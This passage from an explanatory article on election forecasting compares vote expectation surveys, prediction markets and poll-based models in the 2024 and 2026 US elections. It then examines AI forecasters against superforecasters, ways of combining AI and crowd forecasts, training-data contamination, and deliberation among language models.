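| Time before the election | Polls | Expectations | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | 338 | 83% | 76% |
| 91 to 180 days | 91 | 74% | 56% |
| More than 180 days | 205 | 48% | 63% |

Rothschild and Wolfers could not explain why expectations were no better than a coin toss more than 180 days out. Their breakdown by country suggests that Australia is much of the reason. It supplied 86 of the 205 polls taken that early, all from just two elections, and expectations were right in only 24 per cent of them. Without the Australian polls, expectations lead in all three periods, by 83 to 80 per cent, 76 to 63 per cent and 65 to 61 per cent. So Australia also accounts for much of the advantage in the last 90 days.

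Most respondents in the American National Election Studies expected the loser to win the presidential elections of 1960, 1980 and 2000. Respondents' voting intentions pointed to the wrong winner in those three elections and in 2004.

Graefe (2014), in *Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections*, found that the majority named the winner in 193 of 217 US surveys from 1932 to 2012, which leaves 24 failures. To forecast vote shares, Graefe used an equation fitted to past surveys. PollyVote's *US 2024 -> Expectations* gives an updated version:

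incumbent party's vote share = 41.4 + 15.9 × share of people who expect it to win

If 60 per cent of people expect the incumbent party to win, the equation forecasts that it will get 50.9 per cent of the two-party vote. The equation predicts a victory only if more than about 54 per cent of people expect one.

PollyVote reports that over the last 100 days before each of the seven elections from 1988 to 2012, these forecasts had an error 51 per cent lower than polls and 6 per cent lower than prediction markets. The 51 per cent figure needs the same caution as the Iowa result, because a fair comparison would also convert the polls into forecasts with an equation fitted to past elections. The 6 per cent gap is small, given that it comes from only seven elections.

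Graefe's *Accuracy gains of adding vote expectation surveys to a combined forecast* reports that averaging polls, markets, experts and statistical models would have beaten expectation surveys in the elections from 1992 to 2012.

Expectations have a good record in Britain too. Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck, in *Vote Expectations Versus Vote Intentions*, compared one model based on expectations with seven based on intentions and found that expectations did better. They used 449 months of data from 1950 to 2017, but Britain held only 19 general elections in that time.

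### Trump's price in 2024

From mid-August 2024, prediction markets consistently gave Donald Trump a higher chance of winning than the leading poll-based models did. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compares the accuracy of the markets and the models, partly using data that Kalshi provided. In the last month of the campaign, Trump's chances averaged 57 to 60 per cent in the markets without tight betting limits and 50 to 51 per cent in the models. The table gives average daily Brier scores.

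| Forecast | National race | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

The national column contains 30 days of forecasts but only one outcome. A constant forecast of 57 per cent for Trump has a Brier score of 0.185 if he wins and 0.325 if he loses, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. If a small shift in votes had given Kamala Harris the victory, the same prices would have scored worse than the models. Even if the true probability were 57 per cent in every election, it would take about 800 independent elections for the average score of a 57 per cent forecast to beat that of a 50 per cent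 forecast by two standard errors.

The seven battleground states provide less evidence than seven independent results would. Trump won all of them, and polling errors tend to go the same way in similar states, so any forecast that leaned further towards him was likely to score better in most of them. A single outcome also can't show how to combine the two forecasts, because the best weight in hindsight is always 100 per cent on the one that gave the winner the higher chance.

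Crane and Strumpf also calculated what a trader would have earned by betting on each model's forecasts against Kalshi's prices. A trader following FiveThirtyEight in the national race would have lost 92 cents per dollar staked. That loss mostly reflects the same election result again, because following the model nearly always meant buying Harris contracts, which ended up worthless.

The gap was smaller in the Senate races, where FiveThirtyEight was only slightly less accurate than the markets. In the House districts, FiveThirtyEight was clearly more accurate than Kalshi, whose contracts had been open for only six days and had drawn $236,000 in total. This fits the evidence from influenza that markets with little trading forecast badly, though a week of House forecasts is also a small sample.

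Critics had said that the markets favoured Trump because their traders were unrepresentative. Kalshi's election traders were indeed 86 per cent male, and half were under 30, but those who made only one trade put 73 per cent of their money on Harris. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 per cent of the volume, and the politics of their home areas did not predict which side they took. These findings make it less likely that Kalshi's price simply reflected its traders' political preferences, but they do not show that the price was right.

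### The trader who paid for polls

During the campaign, one trader used several Polymarket accounts to build a position on Trump reported at more than $30 million. The trader said the bets drew on privately commissioned polls that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. This question uses the same idea as an expectation survey, and it may also reach voters who don't want to reveal their own choice. If the polls were sound, the market added to the models, because its price responded to information that no public model had.

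The other reading is that one rich trader pushed the price up. Polymarket's average price for Trump in the final month was 59.5 per cent, 2.4 points above Kalshi's and one to two points above the betting exchange Betfair and the bookmakers. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of Polymarket's higher price the trader caused. Since Kalshi's price was also more than six points above the models, the trader's direct effect on Polymarket explains at most part of the gap between the markets and the models. But traders elsewhere could see Polymarket's price and may have followed it, so the other markets are not independent confirmation.

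Informed traders and manipulators both move a price by buying, so a large purchase doesn't show which kind of trader made it. The economist Rajiv Sethi first suggested that manipulation was likely, but withdrew this two weeks later, after the trader's identity and motive became known. Trump's victory made the trader rich, but one outcome can't show whether the private polls were accurate or the trader was lucky.

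### The 2026 midterms

Midterm elections have many more races, though a national swing still affects them together. The markets did poorly in the 2022 midterms. *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, lists four possible explanations: the markets were unlucky, they overcorrected for the polling errors of 2020, bettors relied on conservative media, or markets add no real information to polls.

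By September 2026, prediction markets broadly agreed with polls that Democrats would do well. In *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, Yglesias (2026) writes that the markets were perhaps slightly less confident than forecaster Nate Silver's model and, in his view, added little to polling. Other elections that year had given reasons to doubt the markets. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal on big surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

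The Democrats won in November, as the markets had predicted, though there were a few surprises (Reuters, *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises*, 2026). *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) reports that the markets also largely did better than late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. But like the Iowa comparison, this one measures the markets against raw polls.

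The New York Times compared prediction markets with forecasting models and found that the markets were no more accurate for most of the campaign, according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). The markets did better as election day approached and the polls and forecasts became outdated.

Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, writes that the FiftyPlusOne model's forecasts were better calibrated than those of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. In FiftyPlusOne's own analysis of individual races, its model ranked first for the House and second to Silver Bulletin for the Senate. Morris works for FiftyPlusOne and so has an interest in the result.

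The late improvement matches the Iowa data, in which the market also performed best relative to projected polls in the last 30 days. This pattern contradicts the claim that markets are most useful months ahead. If stale polls explain the markets' late lead in 2026, prices would be most useful for updating a model after its last good poll, and a fresh poll could remove much of that advantage.

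## Do human crowds add to AI forecasts?

The main advantage people have had over statistical models is access to information outside the models' data, such as yesterday's news. AI forecasters built on language models can use this information too, and as they get better at it, human crowds have less to add. Given a question, these systems search for recent articles, look up how often similar events have happened, and produce a probability within minutes.

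### AI forecasters against the best humans

ForecastBench is a continuing test in which AI systems answer yes-or-no questions about future events. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and polls, and half from regularly updated statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The benchmark uses this index, after adjusting the Brier score for how hard the questions were:

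index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores in the autumn of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special preparation. On this scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 50. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of 0.097, and 62.8 to one of 0.138.

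The human forecasts in this comparison are out of date. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on one day in July 2024, while the AI systems keep answering new questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also says that its own adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the benchmark leaves out teamwork, advanced aggregation and updating. The human score is therefore a plain median of separate answers, and the same people could probably produce a better crowd forecast.

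Metaculus avoids the first problem by having ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
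| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot, so part of the bots' collective result came from combining their forecasts. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concluded that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. It is less clear how well they do on unusual ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

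### Who improves on the market price?

For its market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market's price on the due date, which was newer and slightly more accurate. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Dominus describes this as losing to the price the forecasters were shown, but an entry that copied that older price would also have lost to the newer one.

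Two entries came close to a statistically significant lead over the market. The leading AI system, made by the company Cassi, had a Brier score 0.022 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' median was 0.017 better. Both leads are significant without the correction, which is reasonable to omit here because other people had singled out both entries before Dominus ran the tests. The superforecasters' lead is based on only 57 questions.

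The best AI system and the best humans therefore both seem to have information that is missing from the price. If it is the same information, combining their forecasts would add little. We can't yet tell from ForecastBench whether it is, because Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which could test this properly if the AI systems and the humans answer the same questions.

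### The AIA Forecaster and the market

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a mix of AI and market forecasts performs. The paper's system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, has ten AI agents search the news and forecast separately. A supervisor agent runs more searches to resolve their disagreements and produces one forecast. The system then extremises that forecast, moving it closer to 0% or 100%.

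The researchers estimated the weights by regressing the outcomes, coded as 1 or 0, on the AI forecast and the market price. They required both weights to be at least zero and to add up to one, and chose the pair with the lowest Brier score. They repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much the weights varied. To score the mix fairly, they forecast each question using weights fitted on all the others.

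| | ForecastBench market questions | Heavily traded markets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 76 | 1,610 |
| Brier score of the AI | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Brier score of the market | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Weight on the AI | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Weight on the market | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Brier score of the mix | 0.079 | 0.106 |

On the ForecastBench questions, combining the AI forecast with the market price was less accurate than using the AI forecast alone, and Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing. This is weak evidence, because there were only 76 questions and the 95 per cent interval for the market's weight runs from 0 to 0.58.

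The AI forecast had probably also used the market price already, which would explain why adding it again didn't help. The forecast's score of 0.075 matches that of a version given the market price with each question. Without the price, and with prediction-market websites blocked, the system scored 0.085. Access to the price therefore lowered its Brier score by about 12 per cent.

On the heavily traded markets, combining the AI forecast with the market price gave a Brier score 16 per cent lower than the AI's alone and about 4 per cent lower than the market's alone. The scores and weights imply that the two forecasts typically differed by about 21 percentage points and that their errors had a correlation of about 0.8. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If both forecasters give 70 per cent to an event that doesn't happen, both are wrong by 0.7, even if 70 per cent was the right probability.

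The 1,610 questions come from 322 markets at five dates each, and all the markets closed within seven weeks in spring 2025, so they are weaker evidence than 1,610 independent questions would be. But the interval for the AI's weight, from 0.12 to 0.47, is well above zero, so the finding that the AI deserved some weight is fairly secure for that period.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) is less favourable to AI. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the information that leading language models added to the price of a busy market stayed near zero and did not increase as the models grew. Superforecasters added far more in the one round with human data. The AIA Forecaster's different result may come from its news search. In a test on 64 live markets, the system had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than always answering 50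 per cent.

Trading profits are another sign that some AI systems have information not already in the market price. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a claim by the founder of an AI forecasting company that its AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A single case could be luck. But if AI systems now trade on a large scale, market prices no longer reflect only human judgement, and a test that adds the price to an AI forecast is partly combining AI forecasts with each other.

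### Giving the crowd's forecast to a language model

Access to the price improves plain language models' forecasts much more than it improved the AIA Forecaster's. ForecastBench runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. According to Dominus, they typically score 51.5 on the index without it and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would score 70.9. The human crowd supplied nearly all of these models' accuracy, and the models' adjustments made the crowd's forecast slightly worse, much as the managers' small changes did to sales forecasts.

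People's written comments were less useful than their prices. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave three leading models forecasting questions along with facts and background from Metaculus comments. In one set of runs, the extra material lowered the average log score from 0.567 to 0.529, where lower is better, but the standard error was as large as the improvement. In another set, it made almost no difference. One of the three models, Gemini Pro 2.5, had first compressed the comments into short summaries, which may have removed the useful details. The questions came from a tournament for bots, so bots may have written some of the comments.

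### What if AI and human forecasts converge?

Jeddi and colleagues (2026) found that more accurate AI forecasts also tend to be more strongly correlated with combined human forecasts, according to Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. A higher correlation usually means that people have less to add. When two forecasts have the same Brier score, the diversity prediction theorem gives the exact effect of averaging them:

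Brier score of the average = Brier score of each − (mean squared gap between the forecasts) / 4

If AI and human forecasts are equally accurate, that is a reason to combine them rather than drop the human ones, because averaging always helps unless the two forecasts are identical. But the gain shrinks quickly as the forecasts converge. If the AI's and the crowd's forecasts have the same average and each have a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the mean squared gap between them is 2 × 0.3² × (1 − correlation).

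| Correlation between the forecasts | Typical gap, in percentage points | Reduction in Brier score from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 19 | 0.0090 |
| 0.90 | 13 | 0.0045 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 0.0023 |
| 0.994 | 3 | 0.0003 |

The last row uses a correlation that, according to Dominus, Good Judgment reported between one AI system's forecasts and the market prices the system had been given. If both had a Brier score of 0.11, averaging them would lower the score by about a quarter of one per cent.

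AI and human forecasts could converge simply because both are getting closer to the truth. Suppose the true probabilities of the events have a standard deviation of 0.3, the crowd's forecasts are typically off by 10 percentage points and the AI's by 20, and their errors are unrelated. The correlation between their forecasts is then 0.79. If the AI improves until it is also typically off by only 10 points, the correlation rises to 0.90, even without the AI using the crowd's forecasts. The crowd can then remove less error than before, because the AI has less error left, but averaging the two forecasts still halves the avoidable part of the AI's Brier score, from 0.010 to 0.005.

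The AI could also be copying the crowd. An AI that starts from a published crowd forecast will be accurate and highly correlated with the crowd, so adding the crowd again will not improve the forecast. The crowd would still be needed, because the AI would get worse if people stopped forecasting. The AI and the crowd may also rely on the same news reports, in which case they will share the errors in those reports even if neither copies the other.

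Correlations alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Dominus found nine sets of forecasts on ForecastBench that had a correlation above 0.99 with market prices. One leading entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67 per cent of questions. But about half of the questions had prices within 5 points of 0 or 100 per cent, where any sensible forecaster would be close to the market.

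The better test is to hide the crowd's forecast from the AI. When Alur and colleagues did this, the AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 0.085, still better than the market's 0.096 on the same 76 questions, so copying can't explain all of its accuracy. The test isn't perfect, because news articles often quote betting odds. The AI's score improved once it could see the market price, so the crowd still added information.

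### Crowds made of AI models

Replacing the people in a crowd with AI models is another way to remove noise. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions from a forecasting tournament and found it statistically indistinguishable from the combined forecast of 925 people (recounted in Douven, 2026, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*). With only 31 questions, the test could have missed a considerable difference in either direction.

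AI models are trained on many of the same texts, so their errors are likely to be correlated, which limits how much averaging their forecasts can help. Averaging repeated runs of one model reduces only the randomness in its answers. For the AIA Forecaster, averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114, and most of the benefit came from the first few runs. Adding weaker models can make the combined forecast worse. In the Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, compared with −0.3 for the ten best.

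Douven asked 15 language models about 254 questions from the play-money market Manifold, without letting them search the internet. Of these questions, 94 were decided after every model's training had ended. The plain mean of the models' forecasts on those 94 had a Brier score of 0.313. A logistic regression that learned a weight for each model scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. Both did better than every individual model.

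Douven attributes this to the models' different errors. The regression hardly favoured the more accurate models, but it tended to give larger weights to models whose errors were less correlated with the others'. With only 15 models, though, that relationship (a correlation of 0.48) could be due to chance. A simpler possible explanation is that much of the improvement came from pulling overconfident forecasts towards 50 per cent. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, which is better than the neural network and only slightly worse than the regression. One of Douven's formulas, which uses only the difference between two models' forecasts, can't produce a probability below 27 or above 73 per cent, and it scored 0.243.

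Peng and colleagues used far more data, with 70 AI forecasters in 16 groups that each shared more than 1,000 questions. They tested whether two weaker models combined could match the most accurate model in their group. With weights learned on separate questions, at least one pair did so in 11 of the 16 groups, and the best pair came within 5 per cent of the top model's Brier score in all 16. Each group had about 70 pairs on average, so the best pair's result may be partly luck. Adding more models did not reliably help. They also cite Aitchison and colleagues (2026), who found that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, and that a weaker but different model can contribute more to a combination.

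A human crowd might improve the best AI's forecasts more than another AI model with similar training would, even if the crowd is less accurate.

### When the AI has already seen the answer

Tests on past events can overstate an AI's skill because its training data may include the outcome, a problem called contamination. In Douven's first 208 questions, most of which were decided before the newest models' training ended, the mean forecast of five small models had a Brier score 36 per cent higher (worse) than that of ten leading commercial ones. On the 94 questions whose outcomes could not have been in any model's training data, the gap was only 9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the commercial models, was right on 70 per cent of the questions decided before its training ended and 44 per cent of those decided later.

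Contamination also distorts tests of whether human crowds add information. If the AI's training data included some outcomes, the best-fitting mix of AI and human forecasts will give the AI too much weight and make the crowd look useless. There is a related problem with learned weights, which Douven had to fit on older questions and then apply to new ones. Some models had learned the answers to the older questions in training, while others had not.

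A search engine can leak answers as well. Suppose someone tests an AI on whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December 2024, using only information from before August. A search may return an article about the share price that has since been updated with the answer. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65 per cent of their search results contained leaks. Replacing the forecasts on the most suspicious questions with 50 per cent raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so leaks probably don't explain the system's results.

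Douven also compared each model's forecasts with Manifold's prices on the date the model's training ended, and found that the models' Brier scores were on average almost twice as high as the market's. For the newest models, about three quarters of the questions had been decided by then, so this partly compares closing prices with what the models had learned about the outcomes in training. This problem is smaller for GPT-5.4, because 181 of the 208 questions were still open when its training ended. It scored 0.347, against 0.204 for the market.

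Douven's result doesn't contradict Schoenegger's. Douven points out that the 925 people in Schoenegger's study each answered at one point in time, whereas Manifold's traders could react to each other and to the news for months. The models in Douven's study also had no access to news, so their results are weak evidence about systems that search for it.

### Do AI models gain from deliberation?

Schneider and Schramm let groups of three models read each other's forecasts and reasoning on 202 questions and then revise their own. In groups of three different models with the same background information, the median forecast's log score improved by 4 per cent, from 0.501 to 0.481. The p-value was 0.017, which is not quite significant after allowing for the four versions of the experiment. Groups with different information improved by a similar amount, but the result was too variable to be significant.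 Groups of three copies of one model did slightly worse after deliberating, though this could be chance.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had groups of three small models from different companies chat and try to agree on forecasts for 44 events at the 2026 World Cup (12 group winners and 32 knockout matches). In 31 events, the average of the groups' forecasts was closer to the outcome than the average of the models' independent forecasts. The groups' average was also statistically indistinguishable from Polymarket's price, although the models had no internet access and their training had ended before the tournament draw. Favourites won 35 of the 44 events, so general knowledge of which teams are strong would have helped a lot.

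Groups of copies of one model gained nothing from talking when estimating quantities and reviewing scientific papers, as in the earlier experiment. Copies tend to repeat the same mistake, so they are less able than different models to correct each other. However, Google's Gemini model on its own forecast the World Cup more accurately than the groups did. It had been the least accurate of the three models at reviewing papers and detecting sabotage by another AI, so nobody could have confidently chosen it beforehand.
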